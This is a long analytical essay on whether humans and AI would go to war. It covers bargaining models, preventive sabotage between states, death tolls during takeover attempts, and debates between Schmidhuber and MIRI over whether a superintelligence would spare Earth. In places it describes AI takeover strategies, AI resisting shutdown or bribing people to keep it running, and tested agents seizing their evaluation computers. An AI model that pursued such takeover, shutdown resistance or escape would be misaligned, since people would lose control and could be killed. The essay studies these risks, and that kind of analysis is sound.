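Goldstein expects AI to gain power in jumps because more data and computing power make models better, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI can help improve AI. Each jump could change the odds of winning a war between humans and AI before the two sides had agreed on terms based on the old odds.

Some of the most likely compromises would change each side's odds of winning a conflict. An AI that accepted an off-switch would immediately become weaker and would have to rely on people's promise not to use it. If people allowed an AI to improve itself a little, they would be a little less able to stop it from going further. States have the same difficulty with strategic territory. Fearon describes how Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in 1939, largely because the Finns thought he would use the advantage to demand more.

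People and AI might also disagree about who would win a war, because benchmark scores don't measure those odds and there has never been such a war to learn from. Suppose people put the AI's chances at 5%, the AI puts them at 50%, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources. People would then expect to get 76% of the original total by fighting, and the AI would expect 40%. No peaceful split could give both sides that much, because the shares add up to 116%.

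A war with an AI might be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has cities and civilians to protect. An AI may have neither, so people would have little to offer it in return for restraint. Goldstein's suggestions include better measurement of what AI can do, a cap on how fast it improves, and a physical territory for AI, perhaps in Antarctica, that would give both sides a border to respect. The territory might help contain a war, but it would also give a misaligned AI a base.

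A more obvious remedy is to promise AI systems that nobody will delete them or alter their goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that this would be too fragile. In their game, people get a payoff of 5,000 if they attack an AI that doesn't resist. They could give up 1,500 of that to treat the AI better, and the AI would then prefer obeying (1,500) to fighting (1,000). People would still have 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if the one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no such deal would exist, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000.

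The promise is also hard to believe, because people have to give something up each time they treat the AI better. They could break the promise whenever they had to give up too much, and they would have a strong reason to break it early if they expected the AI to become more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue, much as companies can. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But a court could enforce an ordinary trade, such as an AI providing a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each trade leaves both parties better off, and a war would end all future trade between them. If they expect to trade enough, peace is worth more to each of them than winning a war.

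Trade is a good answer to the early-or-never problem because it gives the AI something to lose. It doesn't fully solve the commitment problem, since an AI that earns computing power can use it to become stronger. It also works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that could last a long time, even if AI becomes better than people at everything, because an AI might still gain by buying human work and spending its own time on more valuable work. *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that a sufficiently capable AI could use the matter in people's bodies to make a better trading partner. Either way, an AI that needs nothing from people has no commercial reason to avoid conflict, so trade protects people best against near-peer systems.

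### States that fear a rival's AI

Governments could face the same choice as the people in the two-period example. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI and might be able to dominate every other country if it didn't.

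There are precedents for considering a preventive attack in such a situation. Early in the nuclear age, Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. With AI, a state could start with much milder measures. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps that begins with spying, followed by secret sabotage, such as tampering with training data to make a model worse than expected. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then physical strikes on them, and finally wider war.

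*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the ease of sabotage could keep the peace. No state would gamble on a bid for dominance if it expected its rivals to disable the project before completion. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state could bury its data centers to protect them, but construction could take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

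Hendrycks and colleagues thus use the threat of preventive attack to argue for stability, whereas in Fearon's model it leads to war. The two are compatible, since Fearon notes that a rising state may choose to limit its own strength to avoid an attack, which is what the deterrence scheme is meant to achieve. For this to work, the rising state has to prove that it has stopped. Its rivals have to notice a dangerous project in time, have a form of sabotage that works, and be confident that the target won't respond with something worse. An intelligence explosion would make all of this harder by leaving less time.

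Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff needs maintenance, and they recommend inspections, clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, and data centers far from cities. They also fear that officials in a race would tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

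*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to the same situation and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state builds superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the scheme by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilizing measures can turn this impulse into deterrence. If they are right that states would threaten sabotage anyway, the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts the scheme. A war between nuclear powers over data centers could kill a vast number of people even if every AI involved did exactly what its owners wanted.

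### Deaths during a takeover

A near-peer system that tried to take over might also kill more people than a far superior one would. Paul Christiano argued this in a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. A weak AI might have to threaten people to make them back down, and might carry out some of its threats. Killing people might also be its only way to be sure they could not interfere. Christiano thought these reasons for killing people would almost disappear for a very powerful AI. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep humanity's chance of seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion.

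In Redwood Research's notes on takeover, Ryan Greenblatt gives further reasons. An AI that had seized most but not all power might exterminate people to protect its position. Failed attempts could also kill many people before any attempt succeeded. The more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it would be that at least one would benefit from causing mass deaths, for instance by starting a pandemic. Measures that only delayed a takeover could therefore still save lives if they prevented some of these attempts.

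Greenblatt guesses that the struggle for power would kill about 25% of people on average, though he thinks it could kill almost nobody or a majority of humanity. He puts the chance that it causes extinction at 5%. These figures assume that people have not already gone extinct through industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth of AI-run industry that could make Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. He considers extinction through industrial expansion more likely, at 15%.

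A slight concern for human life would do little to reduce these deaths. An AI that valued everyone's survival at a millionth of what it hoped to gain would still kill everyone if that raised its chance of victory by 1%. Practical needs might restrain it more. Greenblatt notes that an AI might spare people in order to keep human allies for a while, and one that relied on people to run power stations could not kill them all without losing its electricity supply. The most lethal stage might therefore come fairly late, when an AI no longer needs people but still has reason to fear them.

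### Rivalry between AI systems

Christiano thought that if humanity died after an AI takeover, the most likely reason would be conflict between powerful AI systems rather than conflict between AI and people. An AI with no competitors gains almost nothing by growing a few days faster, because the resources will still be there, but an AI with a competitor could use a few days' lead to capture a much larger share of them. An AI that would otherwise have spared people might then take their land and energy to avoid losing to its competitor.

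Greenblatt describes a similar problem. Keeping people alive would take a tiny fraction of the resources AI systems could eventually acquire, but it might take a large fraction of what any one of them has during a race. If they cannot coordinate, each may decide that it cannot give up that much while its rivals give up nothing.

Nate Soares, who wrote *But why would the AI kill us?*, doubted there would be long fights over resources. He attributed his disagreement with Christiano to differing views on how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. If one system pulled far ahead within weeks, its rivals would not last long enough to start a race. If several companies and countries had systems of similar ability, Christiano's scenario would be more plausible.

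AI systems might also be better than people at making peace with one another. The 2026 paper *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. That could solve the gunslingers' problem, for example if each AI could prove to the other that it would keep its word. But nothing would oblige them to include people in the deal, and two AIs could settle their dispute by dividing Earth between them.

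The danger from rivalry between AI systems does not end when they become far superior to people. Two such systems could still be closely matched with each other, which would give each an incentive to strike first. So rivalry makes the transition more dangerous than the period after it only if the transition ends with one system in charge or a stable agreement among several.

### Gradual progress and surer attacks

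A gradual transition would give people and the AI more chances to compromise. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argued that rational sides may be able to bargain reliably when power shifts continuously. Under the condition for the endless case, with the same figures as before, the AI's chance of winning could rise from 20% to 90% over 12 periods without ever giving people a reason to attack. The AI would have to concede almost everything along the way, so it might look much like an AI that simply does whatever people ask.

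But by the end of those 12 periods, people would have almost no bargaining power. With these figures, a war they had a 90% chance of losing would be worth nothing to them, so they would not fight even if the AI offered them nothing. Gradual change can therefore prevent a war during the transition and still end in disempowerment. The outcome would then depend on whether people had used the earlier periods to secure protections that did not rely on their ability to fight.

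Weak systems may also fail harmlessly. An AI that attempts a takeover with little chance of success gives people evidence of the danger and time to respond, as when agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. If the early-or-never argument is right, fast replacement should lead more systems to make these unpromising attempts and fewer to wait for a better chance. However, the warnings would be biased, because people would mostly catch systems that were desperate or bad at judging their chances. An alarmed public might also demand a sudden crackdown that gives other systems a reason to act.

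The most serious difficulty is that a far superior system would be much more likely to succeed. A near-peer AI has a motive to attack people but also a reason to hold back, because it might lose. A far superior one has nothing to fear from trying. The expected share of people who die in takeover attempts is

P(attempt) × [P(success) × share killed if it succeeds + P(failure) × share killed if it fails]

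With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| | Near-peer system | Far superior system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it attempts a takeover | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 20% | 100% |
| Share of people killed if it succeeds | 40% | 10% |
| Share of people killed if it fails | 5% | – |
| Chance of takeover | 6% | 80% |
| Expected share of people killed | 3.6% | 8% |

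In this example, a takeover by the near-peer system kills four times as many people, but the far superior system causes more deaths on average and is over 13 times as likely to end up in control. The table also leaves out later deaths, such as those from industrial expansion.

The most important figure is the 80% chance that a far superior system would attempt a takeover. If that chance were 20%, its expected death toll would fall to 2%, below that of the near-peer system, although a takeover would still be more than three times as likely. A far superior system would not need to take over to protect itself from people, so the comparison depends on whether it would have any other reason to attempt one.

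## The case that a far superior system would leave people alone

Some writers think that a system with nothing to fear from people would have no reason to harm them. They expect it to be busy with its own projects, mostly far away and mostly involving other systems like itself. The idea is about fifty years old, and some of its early proponents were worried about AI.

### How the idea developed

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin gave a version of this argument to Pamela McCorduck, who printed his remarks in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of AI. Fredkin imagined two intelligent machines, Sam and George, close enough together to exchange information very fast. A person knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Before the person has finished the question, Sam has probably told George more than all the people who ever lived have said. Sam can only reply, "Things in general."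 Fredkin suspected that people and machines would hardly communicate unless the machines condescended to discuss something that interested people.

Fredkin held early forms of both claims. He thought the machines would lose interest in people, but he still considered the transition dangerous. He expected AI, once it became smart, to make in hours the progress that had taken human societies tens of thousands of years, and he worried about who would have it first. It might be a university laboratory that suddenly held immense power, or a lone genius working in secret. He thought humanity could survive this and the other new ways it had found to destroy itself, but probably wouldn't unless many people were consciously trying to.

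Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, first published in full in 1981 and included in *Imaginary Magnitude*, turns the idea into fiction. The Pentagon spends decades and $276 billion building a series of computers to produce a supreme military strategist, but the machines turn to philosophy instead. Golem XIV, the last of the series, tells a group of military experts that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or America's position in the world, and it doesn't change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it. A more powerful machine, Honest Annie, stops responding to anyone after nine months of education. Another computer tells a congressional hearing that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones, meaning questions about what exists.

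Lem's machines lose interest in war while people can still destroy them. The army has already dismantled an earlier model, Golem XII, after several clashes, including one in which it insulted members of a Senate commission. The machines' indifference therefore comes from a failure of training rather than from invulnerability. The designers try to build in loyalty as firmly as evolution builds drives into animals, but a professor in the story warns that an advanced enough computer could still question every value they instill. Golem replaces loyalty with philosophy, and philosophy is fairly harmless. But a machine that rejected its designers' values might just as well adopt aims that required a great deal of land and energy.

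Golem eventually breaks off contact, in what Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* calls an "inexplicable departure from the human world". Lem wrote that readers should take this parting with tongue in cheek. He shared many of Golem's opinions about evolution, but not its view that human emotions are redundant.

Zeljko Svedic argued in a 2015 essay that a far superior system would leave people alone. According to a reply published that year, World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?*, Svedic thought a superintelligence's goals would probably take it deep into the Arctic and then to the stars. The reply compares this to people building a launch pad, who may destroy a beehive or two but have nothing against bees and remove no more of them than they have to.

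The best-known defender of this view is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has argued for it in talks and interviews since at least 2016. His work on neural networks, including a design called long short-term memory, helped make modern speech recognition and machine translation possible.

Recent defenses are less prominent. *When machines won't need us anymore*, a 2025 post on the blog World of Weird Things, suggests that a far superior intelligence would most likely ignore people and retreat into a virtual universe of its own making. Ten years earlier, the same blog had disagreed with Svedic, arguing that an AI would need space and energy that people control, which made conflict more likely than separation. The 2025 post doesn't answer that objection.

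*A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* (2025) is more detailed. It argues that any AI able to improve itself repeatedly would become wise as well as clever, and would value complex living things, including people. Its main thesis is therefore not about an indifferent AI, but some of its supporting arguments would apply to one.

### People would pose no threat

The simplest argument that a far superior system would leave people alone is that it would gain nothing by attacking people who couldn't hurt it. This assumes that people couldn't do it serious damage, and that self-protection would be its only possible reason for killing them.

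In practice, "no threat" has to mean "very little threat", and then the system's costs matter. Suppose that people, if ignored, have a probability *q* of costing the system an amount *V*, and that killing everyone would cost it *k*. If it has no other options, an indifferent system ignores people only if

*qV* < *k*

The argument relies on *q* falling as the system becomes more capable. But *k* falls as well, because a more capable system can kill people with less effort. If *V* is 100 and *q* falls from 20% to one in a million, the expected loss from ignoring people falls from 20 to 0.0001. People are then safe if *k* is 1, but not if it is 0.00001.

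The system would have options other than killing people, though. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* points out that people build fences and develop vaccines rather than exterminate every species that could harm them. Paul Christiano's estimate of how few resources an advanced civilization would need to contain humanity implies that killing everyone would protect at most about a billionth of what the system had. This is an extremely weak motive, but a strictly indifferent system would have no reason to refrain except the effort and resources that the killing would take.

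The argument is entirely about motive and does nothing to rule out side effects.

### Most resources lie beyond Earth

An AI would also have less reason to harm people for their resources if it could find far more elsewhere. In a keynote talk reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), Schmidhuber said that AIs would realize, as people did long ago, that most resources are in space and not in Earth's "thin film of biosphere". Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and he expects AI to go after the rest.

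He had been more specific the year before. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* quotes him as predicting trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. Despite the headline, he expected AI to colonize the galaxy a few million years after that. In the 2017 talk he said a few hundred thousand years, so his dates are rough guesses.

Three premises would together make this a reason to expect safety:

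1. Nearly all the energy and matter a superintelligence could use is outside Earth.
2. The system can reach those resources without first using up much of Earth.
3. Once it has them, what is left on Earth isn't worth the trouble of taking.

The location of the resources isn't seriously disputed, but to reach them the system has to start with the mines, factories and power stations on Earth. The 2015 reply to Svedic points out that people control these and may not want to give them up. Schmidhuber expected superhuman AI to follow very soon after human-level AI, so superintelligence could exist for years before the asteroid factories do. His argument gives people little protection during those years.

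Machines don't need breathable air, fresh water or farmland, so the places that matter most to people might be worth little to them. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* asks why a superintelligence would destroy rare, complex arrangements of matter to obtain elements it could find anywhere. If clearing people out of the way took more effort than mining an asteroid, even a system wholly indifferent to them would mine the asteroid.

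The record so far suggests that a far superior system would not leave people alone, because greater ability has gone with using more kinds of resources, including many that weaker creatures also depend on. Ants live on organic matter, while people also burn fossil fuels and run nuclear power stations, and human industry affects its surroundings far more than any anthill does. A superintelligence might find an energy source that people have never thought of and stop using the familiar ones, but nobody has evidence that such a source exists.

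This argument applies to side effects as well as to motive, unlike the point about threats. If the factories are in the asteroid belt, most of their heat and pollution will be there too. But industry in space could still harm people on Earth, for instance by blocking sunlight.

### Minds attend mainly to their equals

In an interview published as BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber gave another reason not to be afraid. He said that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because those are the ones they can work with or compete against. Politicians, for example, are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He argued that superintelligent AIs would likewise be interested mostly in one another.

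On this account, beings take an interest in others who share their goals, and people would be too weak to be useful partners or serious rivals to a far superior system. Fredkin's version depends on speed instead. Even a machine that liked people might find them too slow to talk to, just as a person would struggle with a conversation in which each word took a year to arrive.

Frogs are also interested in flies, which they eat, though a fly couldn't be a frog's partner or rival. So even if minds look to their equals for company and competition, they also notice anything they can use. The argument about equals therefore depends on the further claim that people and their planet would have nothing a superintelligence wanted.

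It also assumes that there would be several superintelligences of similar ability. If one system pulled far ahead of the rest, it would have no equals unless it created some. If there were several, their interest in one another could turn into rivalry, which might be just as dangerous for people nearby.

A far superior AI might also have attention to spare for people. A person watching ants can't do much else at the same time, but an AI able to run millions of copies of itself could assign a few to people with little effect on its other work. Schmidhuber has particular reason to expect an AI to take an interest in people, because he has worked for decades on building curiosity into machines, and Futurism reports that he expects AI scientists to explore the galaxy out of curiosity. Humanity might be one of the more interesting things within reach. That could be good or very bad for people,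 depending on whether the AI preferred to observe them or experiment on them.

A system's lack of interest in people removes some motives for harming them, including cruelty and the wish to dominate. But it also makes the system more likely to harm them by accident, as builders harm the crabgrass at a construction site in MIRI's example.

### Conflict has peaceful solutions

If a superintelligence did want something that people had, it could probably get it, or an acceptable substitute, without a fight. Fredkin suggested that a smart enough machine could keep people from shutting it off by giving them a few benefits, such as a cure for some disease. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* mentions redirecting human activity and limiting particular human capabilities. The superintelligence would avoid conflict most completely by leaving, either for the stars, as Svedic expected, or for a virtual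 world.

According to this argument, a superintelligence's greater ability would make it less likely to fight people. People often fight because they can't see a better way to get what they want, or because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. A superintelligence would have far more options, including some that don't require anyone's trust.

But greater ability also makes violent solutions easier. If a system indifferent to people needed 5 units of effort to build a new power station and 1 to seize a city's, it would seize the city's. Someone who expects peace must believe either that the peaceful solution would take the least effort or that the system would accept some extra effort to avoid hurting people. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* takes the second view and expects a wise AI to value human life. Defenders who assume the system is indifferent can rely only on the peaceful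 solution being the easiest.

Proponents can reply that even a one-sided war takes some time and material, whereas leaving things alone usually takes none. This is a good answer when the system wants nothing that people have. It is weaker when the system wants the electricity supply, because it would then have to wait, trade or build its own, all of which take time or resources.

Leaving is also less of a solution for an AI than for people, because an AI can send copies of itself into space and keep running on Earth. Retreating into a virtual universe wouldn't take it out of the physical world either, since the computers running the simulation would still need electricity and room. The AI would withdraw completely only if it had some reason to shut down what it left behind.

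The system could avoid a war and still disempower people, for example by preventing them from ever building another AI or by confining them to certain parts of the planet. The argument is mainly about whether the system would have a motive to fight. It gives a reason to expect fewer side effects only if the system counts damage to people as a problem worth solving, or actually leaves.

### What the comparison with ants can support

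Schmidhuber told BCG that people aren't going to kill ants just because people are smarter. He added that ants still weigh about as much in total as humans and far outnumber them.

The comparison with ants is a fair answer to the idea that a more intelligent species must set out to exterminate a less intelligent one. People have long been able to wipe out many ant colonies but have never shown any interest in getting rid of ants altogether. If an AI's attitude to people were similar, they would have little reason to fear a deliberate campaign against them.

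However, the total weight of ants is a poor measure of how they fare when they get in people's way, because it includes every species everywhere, even where people have built nothing. Humanity is a single species that lives mostly in places it has developed. A closer parallel would be the ants on one building site, which construction crews don't usually leave undisturbed. People also poison ants that get into the kitchen, which suggests that their tolerance of ants depends partly on distance.

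Ants may have survived for reasons that wouldn't apply to humanity. They are small enough to live in gardens and cracks in the pavement, so people can cover a region with houses and roads and still leave room for them. Humans need farmland, water and a stable climate over large areas. Ants would also be very hard for people to exterminate. They may therefore have survived partly because human power is limited, and a far superior system would not share those limits.

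In some ways, people are better placed with AI than ants are with humans. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter due to appear in a 2026 collection on AI ethics, notes that ants could never have shaped human aims, whereas people create AI, and its developers have a chance to influence its goals before it becomes powerful. They can also talk to it, and it develops in close contact with people, which might lead to a lasting partnership of a kind that humans and ants never had.

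How much communication would help depends on how wide the gap became. Conitzer writes short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans tell the ants where to find food and where predators are. But they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many colonies because the ants' rules forbid the humans to act directly. In another, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on farms, then release them beside ant colonies so that they can kill the anteaters there. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is, even after the fact. People might likewise be able to tell a superintelligence what they wanted but not understand what it was doing to them.

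Other differences make people less safe than ants. Unlike ants, people could build a rival, in this case a second superintelligence, so they might still be worth watching or disarming. People also own the computers and power stations that an AI would start out using.

The comparison with ants therefore fits best at a late stage, after the system has secured its own resources and made sure that no rival can appear. During the transition, people can still interfere with the system and control things it needs, so the comparison fits badly. Conitzer suspects that many people who talk about aligning superintelligence aren't imagining a system as far above them as they are above ants. The same may be true of people who use the analogy for reassurance, since it is much easier to imagine a clever person who is busy with other things.

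### A smaller place for people

Schmidhuber told the 2017 audience that humans would not remain "the crown of creation", according to TelecomTV. AI would set its own goals and expand in ways that humans couldn't follow. The change would be comparable to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago. In his 2016 talk he said that humans would not play a big role in that future, "but that's ok". He finds beauty in being part of the process and considers it a privilege to see it begin.

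He therefore predicts that people will survive, but accepts that they will no longer make the most important decisions. This could comfort someone who mainly fears extinction, but someone who mainly fears disempowerment could agree with all of it and be more worried than before. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"* is more optimistic about the AI's character but promises even less. It predicts the end of human supremacy on Earth and the "selective preservation of human populations", which leaves open how many people the AI would preserve.

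Schmidhuber has also given a reason to doubt that AIs would leave Earth alone. In the earlier *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he said that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He argued that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give their systems many different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which AIs multiply and dominate, and the survivors will decide afterwards which values were good. In such a competition, an AI that would otherwise have spared people might take their land and energy to keep up with its rivals, as Christiano feared.

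## Why a system indifferent to people might still kill them

An AI could have a use for people's land and energy even if it had no rivals. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argue that an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone even then. Soares made the case in 2023 in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and Yudkowsky defended part of it in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

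Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, brought the argument to a wider audience. They write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, that the most likely result of rushing into smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth in pursuit of some goal and wipes out humanity in the process. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, and don't mean it as a claim of complete certainty.

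The website's page for the chapter *Its Favorite Things* mainly argues that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. The second claim is a forecast, and many people who worry about AI reject it. Soares's 2023 post mostly leaves that forecast aside. When readers objected that an AI might care slightly, he replied that he was only explaining what would happen if it did not care at all.

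In *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in 2018 after his death, Stephen Hawking wrote that the real risk with AI "isn't malice, but competence" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*). His example was a hydroelectric project. The person in charge probably has nothing against ants, but any ants in the area to be flooded lose their home anyway. The anthill could be miles from the dam, and the engineers might never learn it was there.

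### Three routes to extinction

Schmidhuber expects AI to go into space because most of the resources are there. Soares replies that an AI can mine both the asteroids and Earth, so the size of the Sun gives it no reason to spare Earth. An indifferent system would take anything on Earth worth the effort of collecting.

Soares's own example is the energy stored in living things. He recalls that burning everything alive on a square meter of land releases about ten times the energy that sunlight brings to it in a day, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. If he is right, an AI could gain about ten days' worth of sunlight this way, and only once. Soares thinks even such a small head start could matter. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wanted as many as possible would lose some by starting late.

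Land is probably a better example than plants and animals, since an AI would have to start its industry on Earth, where many of the best sites are already farms or cities.

Industrial expansion could also kill people by making Earth uninhabitable, even if the AI never touched their homes. In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano called this risk much more important and easier to believe than the capture of sunlight.

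An indifferent system could kill people through waste heat. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. Suppose AI-run industry started at today's level of energy use and doubled it every year, using fusion or some other source that adds heat to the planet. After a little over nine years, the added heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. A simple radiation calculation gives about 6°C of warming from this heat alone, without any pollution, accidents or weapons, and more than 20°C two years later. It is uncertain whether industry could grow that fast.

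Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month, rather than a year. He thought the delay would be only hours or days in the faster takeoff that MIRI expects. An indifferent AI would still have no reason to accept the delay.

**Removing the people who could build a rival.** Soares's last reason is that people could build a second superintelligence, which might threaten the first even if people themselves couldn't. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them all and blocking every attempt, especially since they would try to evade the monitoring.

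This is the weakest of the three routes because the AI would have gentler options. It could confiscate advanced chips and dismantle the few factories that make them, which would leave people disempowered but alive. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

Killing people could take fewer resources in the long run than guarding them, because guarding would have to continue every year. If guarding everyone took 1 unit of resources a year and killing them took 1,000 units once, killing would take less in total for a system that planned more than 1,000 years ahead and valued resources in later years as much as in early ones.

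The motive to prevent a rival would also fade as the first system grew more powerful, because a second AI built in secret on Earth could hardly threaten one that already controlled the solar system. The other two dangers would not fade in the same way, because a more capable system would probably have more industry and might want more of the Sun's light.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere. Soares says Earth would then freeze. The energy the AI used would eventually become waste heat, and enough of it might reach Earth as infrared radiation to keep it from freezing, but crops can't grow on infrared.

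To save the crops, the AI would have to leave a gap that followed Earth around its orbit. It is easy to work out how much energy this would cost. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere of radius *d*, the distance from the Sun, which has an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*²

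With *R* at 6.4 million meters and *d* at 150 billion meters, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replied by comparing what they would give up by sparing Earth to the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune. The French billionaire had about $170 billion at the time, so that share was $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but being rich is not enough to make him do it.

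The general rule is simple. Let *f* be the share of its resources that an AI would give up by sparing Earth, and let *w* be the largest share it would be willing to give up for people's sake. It spares Earth only if

*w* > *f*

Since *f* is so small, even a very small *w* would be enough for an AI to spare people. Christiano and others think *w* would probably be at least that large. But *w* is zero for an indifferent AI, so even a tiny *f* would be too large.

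A billionaire asked for $77 has another reason to refuse, since millions of other people could ask for the same. There is only one Earth, so an AI that spared it would not face millions of similar requests, but it would still need a reason to spare it. Random generosity would not help much either. If Arnault gave away his fortune $77 at a time, he would reach about 2.2 billion causes, and there are far more possible causes than that.

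Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, it wouldn't need much solar power to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

Even if an AI left some sunlight uncollected because the last few collectors weren't worth building, that would help people only if enough of that light happened to reach Earth. If collectors spread evenly around the Sun, inside Earth's orbit, caught half its light, Earth's crops would lose about half of theirs, so people could be in trouble long before the AI finished building.

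### Why trade might not protect people

People might try to pay for their sunlight. Salib and Goldstein think trade between people and AI could last even if AI became better at everything. A standard economic argument for this is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is more productive at every task.

Yudkowsky accepts the law and illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

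| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia spends 25 hours making 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania spends 45 hours making 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, so each has 30 buns and 30 hot dogs.

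This works because the countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gives up fewer buns than it would by making the hot dog itself, and Sylvania gets more buns than it could have made in the same time.

But comparing trade only with not trading leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Suppose that with this land Freedonia could make all its food in 20 hours. It would then save 6 hours by conquest and only 1 by trade. Trade would be better only if the conquest took more than 5 hours of labor per batch of food, averaged over every later batch. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in the Americas, where the native people's labor was not necessarily worth more than their land to the Europeans.

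A second problem is that the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. Ricardo's law implies only that there is some price at which both sides gain. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but if a horse's work is worth $3 a day and its hay costs $5, an owner who cares only about money gets rid of it. Soares points out that many of the horses still alive are kept because people like them.

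An AI that controlled everything would be in the owner's position. If it were indifferent, it would keep people for their work only if

*L* > *U*

where *L* is the value of their work to the AI and *U* is the most it could get from the land, energy and materials that keep them alive. Progress in AI could move both numbers the wrong way, lowering *L* as machines learned to do people's jobs and raising *U* as the AI found better uses for the same sunlight.

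A landowner who does no work can live comfortably because courts protect their property. Property rights could protect people from an AI in the same way, even after their work had become worthless, but only if someone could enforce those rights against the AI.

Katja Grace is more hopeful about trade in *We don't trade with ants* (2023). She disputes the common argument that AI won't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of things worth paying for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or looking for leaks inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would need about 2 kilograms of food a day and might sweep a small cafeteria's floor for $5. Light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour.

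In her view, people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can explain the job or the wage to an ant, and an ant may not be able to remember an agreement for five minutes. AI can already talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply. People also wouldn't need to understand most of an AI's thoughts to make a deal with it. If ants could understand that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both they and people would be better off.

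Grace is right that much of what a weak party offers can't be stolen. Someone who kills the ants, for example, can't then have them clean pipes. This is a good reply to the idea that the strong always do better by taking than by trading, but it applies much less to land and sunlight, which an AI could take without anyone's cooperation.

Working horses can follow commands, but this ability to communicate didn't save most of them. People, unlike horses, can also offer to get out of the way, and it might be cheaper for an AI to pay them to move than to fight them. That could protect people who lived on the site of a planned power station, but if the AI wanted all of Earth's sunlight, they would have nowhere on Earth to go.

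Grace concedes that people will probably become less useful to AI than ants could be to people. But she thinks this could happen well after AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful for some time even if AI had taken all power from them. Their usefulness would help them during the transition, but not once systems were far superior.

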